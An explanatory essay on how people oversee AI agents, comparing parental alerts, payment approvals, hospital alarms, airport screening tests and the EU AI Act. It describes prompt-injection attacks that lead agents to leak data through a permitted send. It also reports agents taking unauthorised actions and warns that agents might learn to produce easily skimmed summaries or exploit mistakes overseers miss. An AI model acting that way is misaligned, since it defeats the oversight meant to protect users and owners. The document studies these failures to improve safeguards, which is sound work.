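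Waiting for a human reviewer also delays alerts. A business owner can usually accept a delay over a supplier's invoice, but a parent may not be able to when a teenager is in immediate danger. The reviewer also reads messages the teenager thought were private. Some teenagers who know this may write less openly or switch to a chatbot with no parental alerts, and their parents would hear nothing. Software checks are faster and expose the conversation to fewer people, but they can miss the same things as the first detector. Few small firms can pay a reviewer, although a bookkeeper who already comes in once a week could check the larger payments.

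### Asking about plans and setting rules

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, since plans are in ordinary language, come before the work starts and appear less often than requests to approve single actions.

But rejection rates alone can't show how closely people read. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something. Most single commands carry out work the user has already requested, so users have less to object to. If 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands needed changing, people who read both perfectly would reject them at these rates. A fairer test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single command for others.

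Asking about plans reduces the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one system that replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision on a plan, and another that prompts the user about the plan and then about the finished code. A shop owner could similarly approve the plan "remind these eight customers, oldest debt first, no legal threats" and read the drafts together at the end.

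An approved plan doesn't guarantee that every later step is safe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

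To catch such cases, the researchers built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and compares every action with the user's limits. In 120 test runs with malicious content, one agent carried out an unauthorised action 52 times without the monitor's blocks and six times with them. With blocking, the agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, compared with 104 without it. Without the comparison with the user's limits, the monitor detected only 38 percent of these multi-step violations, down from 86 percent. An owner's written limits can therefore be useful even if the owner rarely looks at a request.

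People may not write firm limits when given the chance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a third group of 35 people set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received about 11 approval requests each and approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions.

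The researcher added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The experiment can't show why the group approved so much, but it suggests that an owner who never wants an agent to read private messages should choose "never", because "ask" only postpones the decision until a busier moment.

### Removing and ranking alerts

Changing alarm settings can remove many needless alarms if the new setting fits the cases that cause them. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting to sound the alarm until a fast rhythm had lasted ten seconds would have cut the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia by 85 percent. The remaining alarms would all have needed treatment or a note in the patient's record.

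Small changes to an alert's threshold may not reduce the number of alerts. In a case described in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, staff changed the lower limit on a patient's heart-rate alarm from 50 to 48 beats a minute. The monitor sounded 41 more alarms over the next 2.6 hours because the patient's heart rate kept dipping just below 48. Across the patients studied, the typical number of heart-rate alarms was 0.46 an hour before the first adjustment and 0.65 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, an owner who raised an approval limit from €500 to €520 would still be asked to approve a supplier's usual €530 bill.

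Even larger changes don't necessarily relieve fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, a heart and transplant unit switched off ten kinds of signal, delayed its blood-oxygen alarms by ten seconds and gave nurses standard training, but this was not enough to relieve alarm fatigue. Another option is to record events without interrupting anyone. The intensive-care unit in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* silenced its alarms for extra heartbeats in 2014 but left them visible on the screen. An agent can similarly list routine payments instead of asking about each one.

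Ranking alerts by severity helps people see which ones matter. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory** | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| **Warning** | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| **Reminder** | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

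Removing all the reminders would have cut the number of alerts by 42 percent and lost about 1 percent of the interceptions. Some of those 517 prescriptions may have been dangerous, so the hospital would need to review them before removing the reminders. The figures don't prove that the labels changed anyone's behaviour, since the mandatory alerts concerned more serious errors and may have been harder to bypass.

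A comparison between hospitals has a similar weakness. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, Paterno and colleagues found that clinicians accepted all of the most severe drug-combination alerts at a hospital that ranked alerts by severity, and 34 percent at one that did not. The 100 percent acceptance may mean that the software did not let clinicians continue until they changed the order.

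Labels lose their value when a system uses the highest one too often. At the teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2 percent of the top-ranked "very severe" alerts, a single pair of blood thinners caused almost half of those alerts. Correcting the rule for that pair might have helped more than any new label. Specialists don't agree on how many levels to use, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. A lay overseer probably needs only two levels, "act now" and "look when you have time", with anything less urgent in a list.

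### What the message says

More information in a request helps people reject unsafe actions, but it also takes longer to read. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 approval requests each, half of them for actions that would have broken a limit the user had set. Each person saw one of four request designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
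|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| **The exact details of the action** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| **The details, the user's limit and a log of earlier steps** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, with the consequence in one statement** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the true difference from the log could be anywhere from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. A single statement also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. In that case, both designs led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

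An owner who gets 30 requests a day would spend about 17 minutes reviewing them with the fullest design, compared with eight with the short description. Wrongly rejecting safe requests matters more than the extra time. If the study's rates held for 7,500 payments a year, 15 of them wrong, an owner using the fullest design would stop four or five more wrong payments but also reject about 440 more correct ones. With dangers that rare, people would probably reject fewer requests and catch fewer dangers. The fullest design therefore suits the few requests left after filtering better than it suits all 30.

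Warnings also work better when they interrupt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with an AI agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Of those who saw a fixed disclaimer, 2.7 percent noticed that something was wrong, compared with 17.2 percent of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. The benefit depended on how easily people could check. With the interrupting alert, the share who noticed rose from 9.8 to 50 percent for a web search, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent for managing email.

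Warnings can also reassure people too much. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the stronger warnings, because they took the warnings as evidence that someone was protecting them. An owner may similarly feel safe because the agent asks so many questions.

Vance and colleagues found that varying a warning's appearance slows habituation. But if a safety alert looks different each time, a parent may find it hard to tell from a scam. It would be better to give serious alerts one distinctive design and use it for nothing else.

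Designers can also force people to slow down. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which doctors had to enter a password to override an alert. A password or a ten-second wait makes it harder to approve something by reflex, but it gives the person nothing new to think about, and they will soon type the password by habit. Asking for a reason has the same weakness if the system accepts "OK" as an answer. It might work better to have a business owner type the amount they expect to pay before the request shows it, since a mismatch would reveal an error.

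A message should also tell the person what to do. Drew and colleagues describe a monitor that displays "Lead I Fail" when it loses a signal. Few nurses know that this means checking the electrodes on the patient's right and left arms, so the message, though accurate, leaves most of them anxious and unable to fix the problem. A parent who reads "potential safety concern" is similarly anxious and unsure what to do.

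Stating how sure the system is also helps. A parent needs to know how often alerts of this kind prove correct, and can't learn that from a risk score of 0.87. A company can only give that rate if it follows up on past alerts. Until it does, it can at least state who or what checked the case and what remains unchecked.

### When to send it, and what happens if nobody answers

Checking an agent's work partway through a task can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes with checks during the task and sometimes with one check at the end. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time with the intermediate checks, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The researchers used a model to time the checks, balancing the time spent confirming the agent's work against the time spent finding mistakes and redoing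 work.

If an agent takes 30 steps and has a 2 percent chance of an error at each, it has about a 45 percent chance of making at least one. An early mistake could ruin nearly all the work if the owner checks only at the end, whereas checking every ten steps limits the loss to ten steps. The experiment measured time and preference, so it can't show whether people would still check carefully after a month.

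Requests that can wait may be easier to judge together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. An owner who reads 12 payment reminders together may notice that two are addressed to the same customer. But a batch of 500 invoices would bring back the vigilance decrement, and an "approve all" button would encourage rubber-stamping. Batches of ten or so, with the unusual items first, seem a reasonable starting point. A warning that a teenager may be in danger should always be sent immediately.

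If nobody answers, the system has to do something by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers:

- **Routine actions** go ahead, and the system records them.
- **Medium-risk actions** go ahead after a notification and a short chance to cancel, for example 30 seconds.
- **High-risk or irreversible actions** wait until the person approves, rejects or changes them.

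Thirty seconds is too short to protect an owner who is serving a customer, so the middle tier suits only actions the owner could still undo that evening, such as moving a file. A bank transfer to a new account should wait for the owner's approval, even though a delay can also cause harm. If the payment has a deadline, as wages do, the request should state it, and the agent should send a reminder before it passes.

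The same book suggests that software could learn what the user always approves and stop asking about it. The risk is that a tired owner who approves everything would teach the software to stop asking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

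An alert doesn't pause an action until someone responds, so a missed alert needs to reach someone else. A company could resend it by phone after an hour, then contact a second adult the family chose in advance. Calling the police automatically would be a poor default for alerts that are often wrong.

### Breaks, rotation and training

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support people who oversee AI agents. They drew the list from research on automation and human behaviour, and did not test the methods on parents or shop owners. Many of them depend on an employer who can schedule work and reward careful oversight.

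| Support | Parent | Owner working alone | School or firm with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on what the agent may do without approval** | Not relevant to alerts | Yes, in the agent's settings | Yes |
| **Recording one's own view first** | Hard, since the alert comes without warning | Yes, for large payments | Yes |
| **Breaks** | Little use for rare alerts | Yes, by handling requests in short sessions | Yes |
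| **Rotation and shifts** | Only if another adult can receive the alerts | No | Yes, especially for nights |
| **Training and practice** | One rehearsal and a written plan | Doing the task without AI now and then | Regular drills |
| **An overseer who doesn't gain from approval** | Not relevant | An accountant, for the largest payments | Yes |
| **Rewards for careful review** | No | No | Yes, by dropping targets for speed |

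An owner who works alone can adopt the limits, breaks and practice right away, but has no one to rotate with and can't stop benefiting from the firm's work. Doing one month's accounts by hand each year could preserve the knowledge needed to spot a mistake, but it takes time the owner bought the agent to save. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that builds such a system may lose customers to one that doesn't.

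Parents have even fewer options, and most of these depend on the company that sends the alert. The company could show a clearly labelled sample alert when a parent links an account, and ask the family to choose a second contact. Practice may have some effect. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, more than 90 percent of people who noticed the attack after one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. But they were a small minority of the participants, and people don't always do what they say they will.

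### Two escalations redesigned

Suppose a parent receives this invented alert as an ordinary push notification: "We noticed a potential safety concern on your teen's account. Tap to learn more." It doesn't say what kind of danger is involved, how urgent it is or what to do. A better version might read:

> **Possible self-harm: talk with Maya today.** At 8:40 p.m. on Tuesday, Maya wrote something that may mean she is thinking of hurting herself. It seemed to be about her own life, not a story or schoolwork. Software flagged it, and a trained reviewer agreed. About 6 in 10 alerts like this are correct. Treat this one as real until you have talked with her. Find a quiet moment, tell her about this alert and ask whether she is thinking of hurting herself. Listen before you offer advice. If she is in immediate danger, call emergency services. For help with what to say, call the crisis line listed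 in the app. To confirm that this alert is genuine, open the app yourself instead of following a link.

The "6 in 10" comes from the earlier invented example with reviewers, and a real company would have to measure its own figure. The message leaves out Maya's words, which protects some of her privacy but means the parent can't judge them. The note that she was not writing a story gives the parent some context. A company should test the wording with parents before using it, because some may read "6 in 10" as permission to wait.

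The owner's request is also invented: "Allow make_transfer, payee 8841, €18,400? Yes / No / Always allow." The owner would have to remember who payee 8841 is, and nothing indicates that the account is new. The redesigned version puts that first:

> **New bank account: €18,400 to Hartmann Tiles**
>
> **Your rule:** "Ask me before paying any new account."
>
> **What is different:** The account number came from an email on Monday. The last six payments to Hartmann went to another account.
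>
> **Not checked:** Whether Hartmann sent the email.
>
> **Before you decide:** Call Hartmann on the number from an old invoice. You may not be able to recover the money once it is sent.
>
> **If you don't answer:** The payment stays on hold. The invoice is due on Friday, and you will get a reminder on Thursday at 9 a.m.
>
> Keep on hold / Reject / I have called, pay now

The owner can now check the one fact that matters with a phone call, which provides evidence from outside the system. The alert no longer includes "Always allow". The call might take five minutes, so it is practical only if the agent stops asking about most other payments. The owner could let it pay known accounts up to €500 each and €2,000 a day, and look over a list of those payments in the evening.

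Some small errors would then get through, but the owner in the earlier example had spent far more time preventing such errors than they were worth. If nearly all payments fell under the new limits, the owner would save most of that time and could use some of it to phone suppliers about new accounts.

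## Testing whether approvals are real, and what to do when they are not

A clearer request helps only if the owner reads it, and you can't tell from a list of approvals whether they did. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. They may well do so, but perfect reviewers would also approve 97 percent if that share of the prompts were harmless.

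### What an approval rate can show

Suppose a share *p* of requests is harmful. The person catches a share *c* of these and also wrongly rejects a share *w* of the harmless ones. Their approval rate is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) + *p*(1 − *c*).

If 3 percent of requests are harmful, a person who makes no mistakes approves 97 percent. A person who rejects 3 percent of requests at random also approves 97 percent, but stops only 3 percent of the harmful ones.

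The approval rate is even less informative when harm is rarer. The owner who gets 30 payment requests a day, one in 500 of them wrong, answers about 660 a month. A perfect reviewer would reject one or two of those on average, and none in about a quarter of months. In those months, an owner who approves everything would have the same record.

An approval rate becomes useful when someone also knows how many requests were wrong. A person can't have caught more wrong requests than they rejected, so if *A* is the approval rate and *p* is the share of requests that were wrong, the person caught at most (1 − *A*) / *p* of the wrong ones. Suppose an accountant rechecks all of an agent's requests for a week and finds that 10 percent were wrong. If the owner approved 99 percent of the requests, the owner caught at most a tenth of the wrong ones.

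### Other signs of careful review

Review times can help show whether approvals are real. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for people who spend less time on each review but approve as much as before, or who spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. These comparisons are more informative than a minimum review time, because an owner can check a familiar supplier's invoice in three seconds, and a request may stay open for ten minutes only because a customer walked in.

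Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether people ask for more information when more is at stake. An owner who opens the invoice before approving €18,000 but not before approving €18 is probably paying attention. But the software would miss a phone call to the supplier and would count a click on "details" even if the owner read nothing.

Written reasons for an approval can show that a person noticed the important fact, such as a new account number. They are poor evidence if people can paste in the same sentence each time. A weak reason doesn't prove that the decision was bad, since the security analysts who judged 83 percent of alarms correctly could rarely justify their answers.

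Someone could also check whether the rejected requests were wrong, but this would miss any wrong requests that were approved. An owner who rejected five payments, all for good reason, would get a perfect score but may have approved 20 other wrong payments. People who reject only glaring errors will do best on this measure. A fall in the number of rejections is also hard to interpret, because the owner may have stopped objecting or the agent may have improved.

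The harm that bad approvals cause matters most, but it is a poor measure because it is rare and slow to appear. An owner who checks nothing can easily go a year without receiving a fraudulent request. Rechecking old approvals finds mistakes sooner but takes a lot of work. If one payment in 500 is wrong and the owner catches half of those, an accountant would have to recheck about 1,000 approved payments to find one mistake.

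Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff. Under Goodhart's law, a measure also becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. If a school rewarded staff for spending longer on alerts, some would simply leave alerts open.

### Planted tests at airports and in a shop

Whoever plants a test knows the right answer, so they can check a supervisor's approvals without waiting for a real danger. Airport security officers look at X-rays of many bags and almost never see a bomb, so for years many airports have used *threat image projection*, which adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag. An officer who misses it gets a message on the screen. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*,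 report that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify officers who miss too much. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Results from many airport security officers can show small changes in attention. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which the detection rate fell by 2 percent after ten minutes of heavy work, then fell faster as the shift went on.

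The scores also seem to measure a real skill. A 2025 study by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, listed among CASRA's research, found that officers' scores on the projected images predicted their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 projected images per officer were enough for a reasonably reliable score, provided the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them on average.

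Projected images sometimes look fake, for example because the item appears in an implausible place. Officers recognise some of these and may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. An owner could similarly learn that planted tests always arrive on the first Monday of the month. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large collection of items that represent the real threats and accounting for how hard each one is to see. For payments, the collection might include changed account numbers, duplicate invoices and slightly wrong amounts. Difficulty matters because an owner who stops a €90,000 payment to a stranger may still fail to notice that the agent has already paid a bill.

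An agent's maker could test a business owner with a fake request to send a known supplier's payment to a new account. If the owner approves it, no money moves and the screen shows what they missed. If the owner rejects it or puts it on hold, the screen should immediately show that it was a test, so they don't phone the supplier. Owners should agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they will come.

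Tests might make owners take real fraud less seriously. If one request in 20,000 is fraudulent, the owner with 30 requests a day gets one about every two years and eight months. Monthly tests would outnumber real frauds by about 32 to 1. An owner who assumes a suspicious payment is another test does no harm if they still reject it, but an owner who is tired of tests may approve it just to clear the screen.

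### How many tests one person needs

If a person's catch rate is *c* and doesn't change, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is *c*ⁿ. The lowest catch rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that gives a 5 percent chance of it. For 12 tests,

*c* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

An owner who passes one test a month for a year can be 95 percent confident only that they catch more than about 78 percent of harmful requests, so they could still be missing one in five.

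| Tests passed, with no misses | Catch rate is above about | Time needed at one test a month |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 55% | 5 months |
| **12** | 78% | 1 year |
| **29** | 90% | 2 years 5 months |
| **59** | 95% | 5 years |
| **299** | 99% | 25 years |

One miss in 12 tests lowers the 78 percent to about 66 percent. Testing for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because five years of results would mix periods when the owner was careful with periods when they weren't.

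Failed tests are informative much sooner than passed ones. Someone who catches 90 percent of harmful requests has only a 1 percent chance of missing two tests in a row. If an owner misses their first two tests, lowering the agent's payment limit right away is reasonable.

A company with many users can estimate their average catch rate well by testing each user once. If it tests 1,000 owners and half catch the planted payment, the average catch rate for that kind of payment is between about 47 and 53 percent. To compare two designs, it would need about 390 owners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 percent.

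An average catch rate of 50 percent could mean that every owner catches half of the harmful requests, or that half of the owners catch all of them and the others catch none. Giving each owner two tests would help tell which, because about a quarter of owners will fail both tests in the first case and half will in the second.

A single school or shop has too few people for such comparisons, but the system's supplier often has enough. Before relying on approvals as a safeguard, an owner could ask the supplier what share of planted errors its customers catch.

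### Whether to send a parent a false emergency

Nobody knows how parents respond to real AI safety alerts. The most direct way to find out would be for the company to send them an unannounced false alert. It might learn that thousands of parents never see the notification, or read it and do nothing, and fixing that problem could save a life.

But regular tests would make real alerts much less believable to parents who knew how common the tests were. In the invented group of 10,000 linked teenagers described earlier, software and reviewers together send about 26 alerts a month, and 62 percent are real. Testing each family with one false emergency a year would add 10,000 alerts to the 310 or so that parents already receive, and only about 2 percent of the total would be real. The company would also learn very little about any one parent from a single test.

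A false emergency can do harm before anyone explains that it was a test. A parent might leave work in a panic, search the teenager's room or call the police. The teenager, who did nothing wrong and never agreed to the test, may face an evening of questions and trust the parent less afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in an agent's output, but missing one of those does the overseer little harm, so their reasons don't justify frightening a family.

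A clearly labelled practice alert could still show whether the message arrives, how soon the parent opens it and whether they can find the crisis line. The company could also ask parents what they did after real alerts. Their answers would be better evidence of how frightened people behave than a practice alert, although parents who ignored an alert may not reply.

An unannounced false emergency might be justifiable in a small study if the parent and the teenager had both agreed to receive one at some point within several months. The parent would have to learn that it was a test as soon as they opened the message, so the study would measure how quickly parents open an alert, but not how well they talk to their child. A company shouldn't do this to customers who have only accepted its terms of service.

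Unannounced drills are easier to justify for school staff, who respond to alerts as part of their job. A school could send an alert about an invented student at 2 a.m. to find out whether anyone answers. It would first have to make sure that nobody could call the police or a real family.

### Letting software do the checking

Suppose owners stop only 15 percent of the planted payments in the pooled tests. If they do well at the start of each session and badly later, shorter sessions may be enough. If they do badly from the first request, as Anthropic's testers did, rest won't fix the problem, because they either can't recognise the danger or aren't reading the requests.

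One response is to stop relying on people for routine checks. Anthropic found that the paid testers got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on, while its automated check, auto mode, performed equally well throughout. Software can also check every action immediately, even when a shop owner is asleep.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions supports this case, because auto mode did better than manual approval. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to letting their data be used for training and analysis. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live business database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The figures of 6.3 percent for manual approval and 2.4 percent for auto mode are for sessions with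 an unrequested action that scored 7 or higher. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 96 automatic ones. Auto mode would then be worse overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Because of this, and because users chose their own mode, the comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers.

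Outside companies have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks to find weaknesses, and the share that auto mode missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models with hidden instructions, and no attempt succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded when the models ran without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

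The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, as saying that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Amazon instead forbids some destructive actions outright, limits what each agent can access, and sets narrower permissions for each task. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does.

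Amazon has security staff who can design those limits, but a shop owner would depend on the limits the agent's maker provides, and could be held responsible for a mistake nobody asked them to approve. Amazon also sells AI agents, so it benefits if customers accept less manual approval.

Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, even though its own testers reviewed commands so badly. The advice may still make sense, because someone who gets one important request a month may read it more carefully than they would the fiftieth request of the day. But they would also need to know enough to recognise a mistake, and software that handles all the routine work gives them less chance to learn.

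### Helping people check

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people oversee agents badly, but conclude that developers and employers should give overseers better support. Agents are meant to handle tasks nobody has fully specified, so developers can't list every failure in advance, and someone has to judge what the agent is doing while it works.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what is happening. The operator then has to take back control in rare, difficult situations, when practice and knowledge matter most. For example, a business owner who hasn't done the accounts for three years may be poorly placed to judge a strange transfer.

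Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent requests permission to act. They also argue that better training won't necessarily remove the need for supervision, because training on users' approval can reward agents for discouraging careful review. An agent might even learn which mistakes its overseer is unlikely to notice.

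Planted tests, breaks, rotation and audits don't depend on people noticing that their own attention has slipped, so they can still work when someone is too tired to judge. But no experiment has tested the full set of supports together. The phone-app students started well, which suggests that untrained people can do well with a short, clear rule, but their later decline suggests that a rule alone isn't enough.

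### Making companies and institutions responsible

Another response is to ask who chose to rely on the overseer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. Green found that most research contradicts the assumption behind these policies, that people can reliably oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Requiring a person to approve each decision can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable. It also lets the vendor and the agency shift blame for failures to front-line employees.

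Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator may likewise take the blame for a failure they could barely have prevented, which protects the system and the company that made it. This could happen to a parent who overlooked one vague notification, or to a business owner whose name appears beside 500 approvals. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

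Green wants to keep human judgement but change who has to justify relying on it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, the agency shouldn't use it, even with oversight. The agency could use the algorithm only after it was approved in a public review of the explanation.

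Public schools could adopt this approach, and Green counts teachers among the officials who apply public policy to individuals. Before buying monitoring software, a district would have to show that staff can answer the alerts and that students benefit. The public would also have a say, whereas Lawrence replaced Gaggle without a school board vote. But public review takes time, and a district that delays useful software may miss students in danger.

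Families and shops have no equivalent of a public review, so a regulator or the provider would have to do this work. Providers are the natural choice because they have the data and enough users to run pooled tests. But a provider that could be liable for every missed danger might protect itself by sending more alerts, which would make fatigue worse. The rules would need to hold it responsible for what happens after an alert as well as for whether it sent one.

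### The facts they disagree about

People who favour these three responses disagree partly about values, such as how much a parent should know about a teenager's private messages. They also make different factual assumptions that experiments could test.

The case for automation is strongest if people rarely catch anything that software misses. Anthropic's testers caught only six things that auto mode missed, compared with auto mode's 937 catches, but they were working on unfamiliar projects with ordinary permission prompts. A business owner who knows the suppliers and gets a well-designed request might catch many more. Researchers could test this by giving owners and software the same planted errors and counting those that only the owners stopped.

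How much to automate, and what support people need, also depends on how well they handle rare requests. If an owner who sees one serious request a month examines it carefully, software can handle the rest. If the owner has forgotten how the accounts work by then, they will need regular practice on work that software could do. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that skills fade with heavy AI use, but it doesn't show how quickly a shop owner's skills would fade.

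The written justifications Green proposes will help if they lead agencies to reject or change bad systems. If agencies treat the justifications as another form to fill in, they may rubber-stamp them, as a tired business owner does with payment requests. Comparing districts that have to publish evidence with those that don't would help show which happens.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest oversight rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since urging Mackworth's watchers to pay special attention had no effect.

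*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets duties for *deployers*, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and an auditor could use those logs to study how people handled the system's requests.

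Parents get none of these protections as overseers. The definition of a deployer in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a separate exemption for people using AI purely for personal purposes. These exclusions spare parents from legal duties, but they mean nobody has to train or support parents the way a deployer would train or support its staff.

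A business owner is a deployer, but an agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk. If the owner used AI to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules would generally apply, and in a one-person firm the owner would have to be the competent overseer.

School safety software may fall outside the high-risk category too. The education uses in the Act's Annex III, as listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are admissions, grading, placement and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Scanning students' messages for signs of self-harm isn't among them. The Act also regulates emotion recognition, but defines it as using biometric data such as facial images, so software that reads only text wouldn't count.

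Under draft European Commission guidelines, a provider can't class a system as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", such as an approval button (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). This partly addresses Green's concern that a human approver can make a risky system look safe.

The high-risk oversight rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives the 2028 date. Systems in use before these deadlines generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by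 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

All deployers, including small firms, already have a weaker duty to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. Since July, they haven't had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An owner who asks an employee to approve or reject an AI agent's payment requests should therefore provide some training, but an owner who works alone has no staff to train.

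The EU measures attention much more directly in airport baggage screening than in AI oversight. Under its aviation rules, many airports retrain officers who miss too many of the fake threats projected onto their X-ray images, and the officers must pass a test before they return to screening. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act set no minimum catch rate for the people who oversee AI and don't require anyone to measure how much they catch.
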